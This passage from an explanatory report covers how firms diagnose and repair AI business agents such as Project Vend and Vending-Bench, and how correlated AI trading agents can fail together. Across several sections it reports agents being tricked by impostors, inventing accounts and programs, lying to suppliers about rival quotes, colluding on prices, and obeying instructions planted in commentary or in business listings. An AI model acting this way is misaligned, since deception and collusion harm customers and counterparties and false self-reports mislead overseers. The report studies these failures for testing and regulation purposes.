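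Then they look for the cause by changing one part at a time. The fault could lie in the agent's model, instructions, memory, tools, permissions or environment (the people and systems it deals with). In this case, it was in the tool that linked the agent to Slack. The tool gave the agent only each user's name, so the agent had almost no way to tell apart two people with the same name.

Several changes would make the trick less likely to work. Suppose the engineers replay the impostor's conversation 100 times with each version of the agent, along with 100 ordinary instructions from the real employee. The figures are invented:

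| Version of the agent | Impostor gets the $5 price | Real employee refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 2 |
| Told to distrust anyone who claims to be staff | 15 | 45 |
| Newer model, same Slack link | 40 | 10 |
| Slack link that shows each user's unique ID | 1 | 2 |

An agent instructed to distrust people still can't identify anyone, so it often turns away the real employee along with the impostor. Showing the agent the ID fixes this underlying problem. A customer might still find another way to talk the agent into a $5 price, so the company could also program the checkout to refuse any sale below cost.

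After choosing a fix, the engineers rerun the past failures and a set of tasks the agent used to handle correctly. They should repeat this regression testing after every change. They also add new cases, such as a customer who really does share an employee's name, or an impostor who says he is locked out of his usual account.

In a staged release, the company first deploys the repaired agent to a few users, here perhaps on one of the seven machines. Andon Labs reports that people usually try to trick each deployment several times a day, so a week on one machine would be a demanding test and would put only that machine's business at risk. The company would then extend the fix to the other six and watch all seven for sales below cost, whatever trick caused them.

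Andon Labs has since changed the Slack link. It also plans to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

### Why agents are harder to repair than ordinary software

The fault at Knight Capital was easy to reproduce once engineers knew about it, because the reused flag started the old code every time. A language model's failure can be harder to reproduce because its output is partly random, so the same conversation can end in a $5 sale on one run and a refusal on the next.

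Randomness also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, ten clean runs after a repair are weak evidence, because the unrepaired agent would produce them 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It takes 59 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, an agent that pays 400 invoices a day would make a mistake every two or three days. Engineers can reduce the randomness for a test, but the agent may then behave somewhat differently than it will for customers.

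The model may also have changed since the failure. Developers replace and withdraw models, and the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. AIgazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on VendingBench as top opensource performer* reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model earned more in a simulated business through Moonshot's own service than through another provider's. This is one comparison on a minor website, and chance may explain part of the difference, but a log should still record the provider as well as the model.

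Records are often incomplete too. To save money, Andon Labs has its automated monitors read short, overlapping stretches of messages, and they often can't check whether an agent's statement is true. A second model later reviews the exported history in larger pieces. Some models also leave no written record of their reasoning unless their instructions require a summary.

An agent's account of its own actions can be false, so engineers need a log to establish what happened. When an Andon Labs founder asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, it described a nonexistent program that filled a shopping cart and waited for a person to approve the order. Pressed for details, it gave the program's name and a list of its inputs. Engineers who believed the agent could have spent days looking for a bug in that program.

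### Project Vend's first month

Project Vend is probably the best-documented attempt to repair an agent that runs a business. Anthropic's June 2025 report on the project covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

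Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money over time. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others asked for them too, and Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

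Claudius also gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when staff were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The announcement didn't repair the failure because nobody had changed anything that would make the decision last.

Anthropic never found the cause of Claudius's strangest failure. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after it noticed the date and decided that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic can't reliably reproduce the failure because it doesn't know what triggered it, and a long period without a recurrence wouldn't show that the fault was gone.

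### What the second phase changed

A follow-up under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. The business had grown to machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed many things along the way:

| Change | What Anthropic reported | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | No separate result | New tools and instructions |
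| Claudius had to research price and delivery time before quoting them | Higher but more realistic prices, longer waits | A newer model and better web tools |
| The stock system always showed what each item had cost | No separate result | The same newer model and instructions |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half | Better instructions; customers who had tired of asking |
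| A third agent, Clothius, handled custom merchandise | Many of its products made a profit | A laser machine that made engraving metal cubes cheaper |

Cash, the AI chief executive, is an example of a patch that moved a problem instead of solving it. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. A firm that tracked only discounts would have considered the patch a success. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

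Other faults remained. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, because it had confused a vote on the agent's name with a vote on who should have the job. People were able to step in each time because the whole office was watching.

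### A better model or better procedures?

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. To separate the effects, it would have needed at least four shops running at once, with the old and new models each using the old and new tools, and customers who tried equally hard to cheat each shop.

Some evidence suggests that a better model wasn't enough. In Andon Labs' August 2025 report, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the first upgrade in phase two, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. It cancelled them after asking Andon Labs for advice. Sales across all seven machines,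 which used six different models, passed $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly intervened.

Anthropic ranks the required checks among its most effective changes. This is the judgement of the company that makes the model, but it fits the evidence from Andon Labs. Tools and procedures probably explain much of the improvement in ordinary sales, but how much Sonnet 4.5 contributed is unknown.

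Neither kind of change made the agents hard to cheat. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases in their newsroom. Futurism describes a version that had a separate chief executive agent and began with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so the result is weak evidence of how well such defences would work.

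### From a refrigerator to a shop

Project Vend appears to have had no third phase, but Andon Labs has moved on to a larger business. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 with two human employees. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report that draws on the New York Times.

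Early results were poor. Rota errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, put the loss at about $13,000. That is less than two months' rent, and many new shops lose money at first. But in September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a report whose headline described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

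Luna scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend but corrected the plan after talking to the Andon Labs team. Luna also bought too many kinds of candles around the opening, and in June Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) still listed repeated over-ordering of candles among the shop's problems. A cap on candle orders would be easy to add, but Luna might then over-order another product, such as incense.

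### What a simulated business can show

Developers test repairs in simulations because they can't run a real shop 59 times for each one. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' test of the same name, in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. The agent deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

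Several agents compete in a version called Vending-Bench Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with an average balance of $11,182. This is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because that estimate is for a business without rival agents.

A simulation is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because both can face the same kinds of suppliers and customers many times without losing real money. It can also reveal faults before a release. It provides much weaker evidence that an agent would make a profit, because a real shop also has to deal with staff schedules, shoplifters, obscure laws and customers who keep inventing new tricks.

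The score also counts money regardless of how the agent got it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. In a real business, cheated suppliers might stop trading with the agent and unhappy customers would dispute their card payments, which could easily cost more than the agent saved.

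It is also unclear whether a model behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real shop. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and Andon Labs published its own results five days later. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues, according to TechFeed, that no one has established that models can tell a test from real trade. If he is right, it would be unwise to excuse bad behaviour because it happened in a simulation.

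### Why a new model needs the old tests

Faults can also come back when a firm changes models, because a new model may improve on one fault and get worse on another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour found in several earlier models, though it still took part in some price-fixing. It also earned less. To explain this, a post listed on Backlist pointed to Anthropic's own documentation, which said that Opus 4.8 coped less well with agents trying to exploit it.

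Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. A firm that had tested Opus 4.8 and switched to Fable 5 because it was newer would have reintroduced faults that its tests had ruled out.

A new model needs to be tested with the instructions and tools it will use, because engineers design these around the old model's habits. Suppose they told an agent to be firm with customers because the old model gave too much away. A tougher model with the same instruction might refuse people who deserve a refund. TechFeed reported that Opus 4.6 falsely promised refunds in the simulation, while Opus 5 made no false promises but ignored the complaints. The customer doesn't get the money in either case,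 so testing only for false promises would miss the problem.

Suppose a firm has collected 40 past failures and wants 59 clean runs on each before it switches models. That takes 2,360 runs, plus more for the tasks the agent already did well. This is a lot of testing for what may look like a routine update, but the runs can happen in parallel and most don't need supervision. The firm should also keep the old version available during the staged release so that it can switch back, though this works only while the provider still offers that version.

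### Faults nobody reports

Customers who get something free rarely complain, so a shopkeeper can't count on them to report an agent that gives things away. Even people who lose out may not notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade. The agents then bargained without consulting them.

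Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs produced real deals. Its agents made 186, worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the $20 average price. These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. In one example, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

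Participants then rated the deals without knowing which model had made them. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this could be chance, but it could also mean that some of them noticed a difference. They could notice one more easily than most customers because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs, whereas someone who sells a bicycle for $38 would normally never learn about the $65 sale.

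Telling an agent to bargain harder may not fix complaints about poor prices. Some of Anthropic's participants gave that instruction, and it had no statistically significant effect on what they sold or on the prices they got, after adjusting for their higher asking prices. Switching models would have helped more. Anthropic could tell because it had put the same items on sale under both models, and it estimated the price gaps from 782 transactions. A small business with one agent and nothing to compare it with could overpay for months before noticing a problem in its records.

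## Agents that fail together

A firm can test its agent thousands of times and still miss a failure that happens only when many firms' agents act at once. Suppose 50 investment firms each let an agent sell up to $2 million of a certain share per hour, and investors normally trade $40 million of that share an hour. One agent selling its full amount would barely move the price. If a false report leads all 50 to sell their full amounts in the same hour, they try to sell $100 million, two and a half times the normal volume, and the price drops sharply even though every order passed its firm's gateway and no agent exceeded its mandate.

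Agents can act alike because they run on the same model and make the same mistake, or because they read the same faulty data. They can also react to one another, as in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, where each forced sale triggered the next. Finally, they can learn that they all earn more if none competes too hard.

This can happen outside trading too. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* describes a hypothetical case in which agents managing different companies' cash all delay payments in response to the same signal. Each company expects to have more cash for a few days, but its customers are delaying their payments too, and the result could be gridlock.

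### The beta-factor model

When one cause makes several systems fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In the 1970s, they developed the beta-factor model to work out how far nuclear power stations could rely on backup equipment. The model divides each system's failures into those that affect only that system and those whose cause makes every system fail at once. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

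Suppose each of 10 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and β is 10%:

- Chance that the shared cause strikes: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Chance that a given agent fails for a reason of its own: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009
- Chance that all ten fail together: 0.001 + 0.009¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

If the failures were independent, the chance of all ten agents failing on the same day would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively never. With β at 10%, the chance is about 0.001, or once every 1,000 trading days, which is about four years. Each agent fails on 1% of days in both cases, so a firm can't tell from its own agent's record whether the failures are independent. The 0.001 chance is also the same for 10 agents as for 10,000.

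The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause hits every agent, but six of the ten might use one AI model and four another. Engineers have more detailed versions that handle this, but they need more data. The model also assumes that one agent's own failure doesn't affect the others, whereas in a market each sale can trigger the next. Finally, it counts failures but ignores how much harm they do together. Ten simultaneous sales usually cost more than ten times as much as one, but if some agents mistakenly buy while others mistakenly sell, part of the harm cancels out.

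Most importantly, someone has to know β. The 10% here is invented, and trading agents have too short a history for anyone to estimate β from past failures. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

### Do agents copy one another?

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the crowd. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models do this. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four models.

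Eight traders take turns trading an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, white or blue, that is right about the value 70% of the time. They also see the earlier trades and the current price. Before each turn, every trader states what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases after a run of purchases is herding.

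In one version of the experiment, where copying other traders is never worthwhile, the models followed their own hint in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price reacts slowly to trades, so copying others can be worthwhile. There the models followed their hint in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Overall, the models traded the same way regardless of their hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

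The models avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own hint alone and ignored other people's trades. One agent with a bad hint valued the asset at 30 and bought it at 15.52, although the last four trades had all been sales.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the most profitable choice. In the version with slow prices, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore teach them to herd.

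They also changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, selling on good hints and buying on bad ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If 50 firms had used the older model with a data feed that marked good news in red, all 50 agents would have made the same mistake without copying one another.

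### When every agent reads the same thing

Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, so one trader's misleading hint could offset another's. But real agents often read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

The researchers first gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They fitted a line to each model's trades to measure how strongly the model responded to the gap, then compared the parts of the trades that the line didn't explain. The better a pair of models scored on general tests of ability, the more closely these unexplained parts matched. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a firm may gain less than it expects by choosing a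 different supplier from its rivals.

The paper gives a formula for how much the average of these leftover trades varies:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent, ρ is the average correlation between agents and N is the number of agents. The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second doesn't, much like the shared cause in the beta-factor model. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which gives:

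| Number of agents | Variance if agents were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

This experiment is weaker than its statistics suggest. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Several of the models were small, and weak models may match less simply because they are erratic. The leftover trades aren't necessarily errors, since they include possibly sensible reactions to price movements and analysts' opinions.

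Next, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of trading in one share, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents that all ran on the same model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and each agent received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value when a larger proportion of the traders were AI agents. With only AI agents, the average gap was about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Agents that reason alike can therefore make a market work better when their shared information is accurate.

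Finally, every agent received eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The result reversed, and the average gap was five to seven times as large with only AI agents in the market as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. With neutral commentary, all three had traded in the right direction every time.

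The commentary also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they would obey a planted instruction. A false news story would be a gentler test. Because each simulated market used only one model, similarity between different companies' models could not affect the results. The paper shows separately that more capable models trade more alike and that shared false information can wreck a market, but it doesn't show that replacing a weaker model with a better one would make a real market more dangerous.

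The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, agents mostly acted on the information they received, which kept them from following the crowd when each had its own information but made them right or wrong together when they all had the same information. So even if agents don't herd, a false headline that they all read can still harm the market. A regulator worried about common-cause failure should look at where agents get their data as well as which models they use.

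### How alike would real agents be?

Results from other simulations differ. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* that language models generally kept prices near an asset's true value, whether a market contained one model or several. Ouyang and Sui (2026) found in *Dissecting AI Trading* that agents in a simulated auction showed well-known behavioural patterns of human investors. The design of the market probably affects the results strongly.

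The type of AI matters too. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Some were language models, and others used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, keeps a score for each and increasingly chooses the highest-scoring one. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The language models never withdrew in that case but became unpredictable when the investments were middling.

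The researchers attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect". A program that loses money once or twice by staying in the fund lowers its estimate of that choice and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate, even though staying usually pays. Programs that learn this way can all develop the same fault without sharing a model or data.

Some evidence also suggests that agents differ more than the theory predicts. In Alpha Arena, a set of public contests, eight leading models each received $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, Grok 4.20 traded 158 times in one contest, while Alibaba's Qwen traded 1,418 times under the same instructions. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. But the number of trades doesn't show whether the models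 would all sell after the same alarming headline.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. If fifty firms each write their own instructions for the same popular model, their agents may therefore behave more alike than the firms expect.

Evidence from live markets could take a long time to arrive. Professional traders say in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) that they expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, treats simultaneous exits by similar agents as a plausible risk and recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses about markets.

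The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulation called *Project Logos* (2026). It will be used to compare language models that manage investment portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, and to find conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results.

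### Shoppers with the same habits

Shopping agents can share a bias that harms each customer only slightly but changes how a whole market works. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor, ask questions, receive offers and pay. Other agents answer for the businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

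Every model tested strongly tended to accept the first offer it received. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, while later offers often won 7% of the time or less. The paper's estimate of the advantage from replying first is 10 to 30 times, though for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors it was only 4.5 times (60% for the first offer against 13.3% for the third).

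Suppose two restaurants offer the same meal. One replies to a customer's agent in three seconds with a price of $18, and the other replies in five seconds with a price of $15. If most customers' agents take the first acceptable offer, the cheaper restaurant loses most of its orders for being two seconds slower. Each of those customers overpays by $3, which any sensible mandate would allow, but the market no longer rewards charging less. The cheaper restaurant's owner would then do better to buy a faster server than to keep prices low.

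When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers whose agents ran on GPT-4o did 4.3% worse, measured by the value of what they bought minus its price. Customers did 65.4% worse with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% worse with GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned 100.

The researchers also let businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, trying to scare customers away from rivals, or hiding instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that had hidden instructions. A fraudster who finds text that works on one agent can use it on every agent with the same model, and could take $20 million by taking $20 from each of a million customers.

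These percentages will soon be out of date as new models come out, and the first-offer habit may be easy to fix. A developer could require an agent to collect three offers before paying. The simulation was also static, so customers' agents couldn't learn from a bad meal and businesses couldn't adjust their prices. Over time, such learning and price changes could reduce the problem or lead every business to compete on speed.

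### Learning not to compete

Sellers collude when they keep prices high and punish anyone who undercuts the others. Software can learn to do this without an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program received the previous round's prices but couldn't send messages, and nobody told either one to cooperate. On a scale where a firm earns $100 under full competition and $200 if the two firms act as a single monopoly, the programs earned about $185 on average in the main experiment.

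The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other retaliated by cutting its own price, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. Economists expect this pattern from collusion, whereas high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found similar pricing in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Their GPT-4 agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and none to collude, but still settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with instructions to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and lower with instructions that mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. A compliance officer might see nothing wrong with either set of instructions. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting price wars.

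*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies the question to trading. Suppose several traders know that a share is worth more than its price. If they all buy heavily, the price rises at once and the profit disappears. They earn more in total if each buys only a little. The researchers simulated such traders with learning algorithms, which limited their trading in this way and earned more than they would have by competing. Other traders bore the cost, and prices became less informative.

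The algorithms reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, they learned to treat an unexpectedly large price move as a sign that someone had traded too aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively themselves for a while. In markets too noisy for that, they shared a learning fault similar to the hot stove effect. After an unlucky loss from heavy trading, they stopped trying it, so all of them became too cautious. This second way doesn't require punishment, so a regulator looking only for retaliation would miss it.

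Describing newer work by Dou and Goldstein, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

### Would this happen in a real market?

Critics point out that the pricing programs learn very slowly. Those in the study by Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. But a firm can train a program in a simulation before using it, and some trading programs act many times a second. Language models also learn much faster. The GPT-4 agents needed no more than 300 rounds, presumably because their training data included a lot about price wars.

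The experiments are also very simple. The main one had two sellers, 15 possible prices and steady demand. In Calvano and colleagues' tests of larger groups, three sellers earned about $164 each on the same scale, and four earned about $156. Collusion weakened as sellers joined but did not disappear. A large company's shares have far more than four traders, so the result applies more naturally to thinly traded securities that only a few firms deal in.

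A harder objection is that collusion may not survive contact with unfamiliar rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained programs that colluded, then made them compete with rivals they hadn't trained against. The collusion consistently broke down, because the programs had learned the habits of particular partners and what they learned didn't apply to new ones. However, collusion survived when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could use. Firms that buy similar software from one supplier might unintentionally impose such a restriction on themselves.

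The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern is hard to explain if the software only made each station more efficient, but it doesn't prove collusion, because the researchers had to infer who used the software from changes in pricing behaviour. Petrol stations also differ from stock exchanges in many ways, and there is no comparable study of AI agents in live trading.

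### Testing many agents at once

Ross and colleagues argue that regulators should measure how alike agents behave across a market, as well as checking each one. A regulator could ask 50 firms for test copies of their agents, show all of them the same false headline and count how many sell. If each agent sells by mistake in 1% of ordinary tests but 40 of the 50 sell on this headline, the test has revealed a shared weakness that no firm would have recognised alone. The firms could then make their agents confirm such news with a second source, though this helps only if the second source isn't repeating the first.

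Testing for collusion requires a different setup. The regulator could let several firms' agents trade in a simulated market, force one to compete harder and see whether the others retaliate. To catch agents that aren't colluding but are all too cautious, it would also have to compare their profits with those expected under full competition.

Such drills can test only for causes someone has thought of. For other causes, exchanges rely on circuit breakers, which work even when no one knows why the agents are selling.

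## Halting or slowing a whole market

A circuit breaker pauses or slows trading when prices cross a threshold. US exchanges use one rule for the whole stock market and another for individual securities.

### How the US rules work

The market-wide rule follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The exchanges calculate three trigger levels each day from the previous day's closing value, as the SEC's investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* explains. If the index closed at 6,000, the levels are:

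| Level | Fall | Index value | What happens before 3:25 p.m. | What happens from 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index drops to 5,580 at 10:00, trading in all US shares stops until 10:15. If the index then recovers to 5,700 and falls back to 5,580 at 11:00, trading continues, because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day. The next halt would come at 5,220. If the index ends the day at 5,300, the first trigger for the following day is 4,929. A market could therefore fall 6.9% a day for five days, losing 30% of its value, without a halt.

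The limit up-limit down rule for single securities sets a price band around the average price of the past five minutes. With a 5% band and an average price of $20, nobody can trade the share below $19 or above $21. If an agent mistakenly offers shares at $15, the shares still can't sell for less than $19. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The pause allows for price moves with a real cause, according to the SEC, while the band prevents trades caused by errors or a momentary lack of buyers. Because the band moves with the average, a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon.

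### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Both rules took their present form after US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch reprinted an edited summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that track the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

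High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them. With few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. An algorithm with a target of 9% of volume would sell 9,000 contracts a minute when volume is 100,000 a minute, and 18,000 when volume doubles, even if the extra trading brings in no new buyers.

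The price fell about 3% in four minutes and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, buy orders for the contract had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, as prices rose.

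The regulators concluded that the pause had worked. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but long enough for trading programs to reset. However, this was a single pause that came at what turned out to be the lowest price of the day, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without it.

CME disputed how much the large sale mattered. In a statement quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts around. A better comparison is with investors who were selling overall rather than trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, they sold more than 80,000 contracts, of which the algorithm sold about 35,000, or roughly two fifths.

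Trading in individual shares then broke down. Many firms had programs that stopped trading automatically after a sharp price move, and these stopped at about the same time. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but together the firms removed most of the buyers. The only bids left for some shares were placeholders that market makers had entered at absurd prices to meet their obligation to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. A kill switch that protects one firm can therefore add to a market-wide failure if many firms' switches respond to the same price move.

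Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Under that cutoff, the sale of a $40 share for $15 was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood. Traders told the regulators that not knowing which trades would stand had made them less willing to trade.

### Price bands and 24 August 2015

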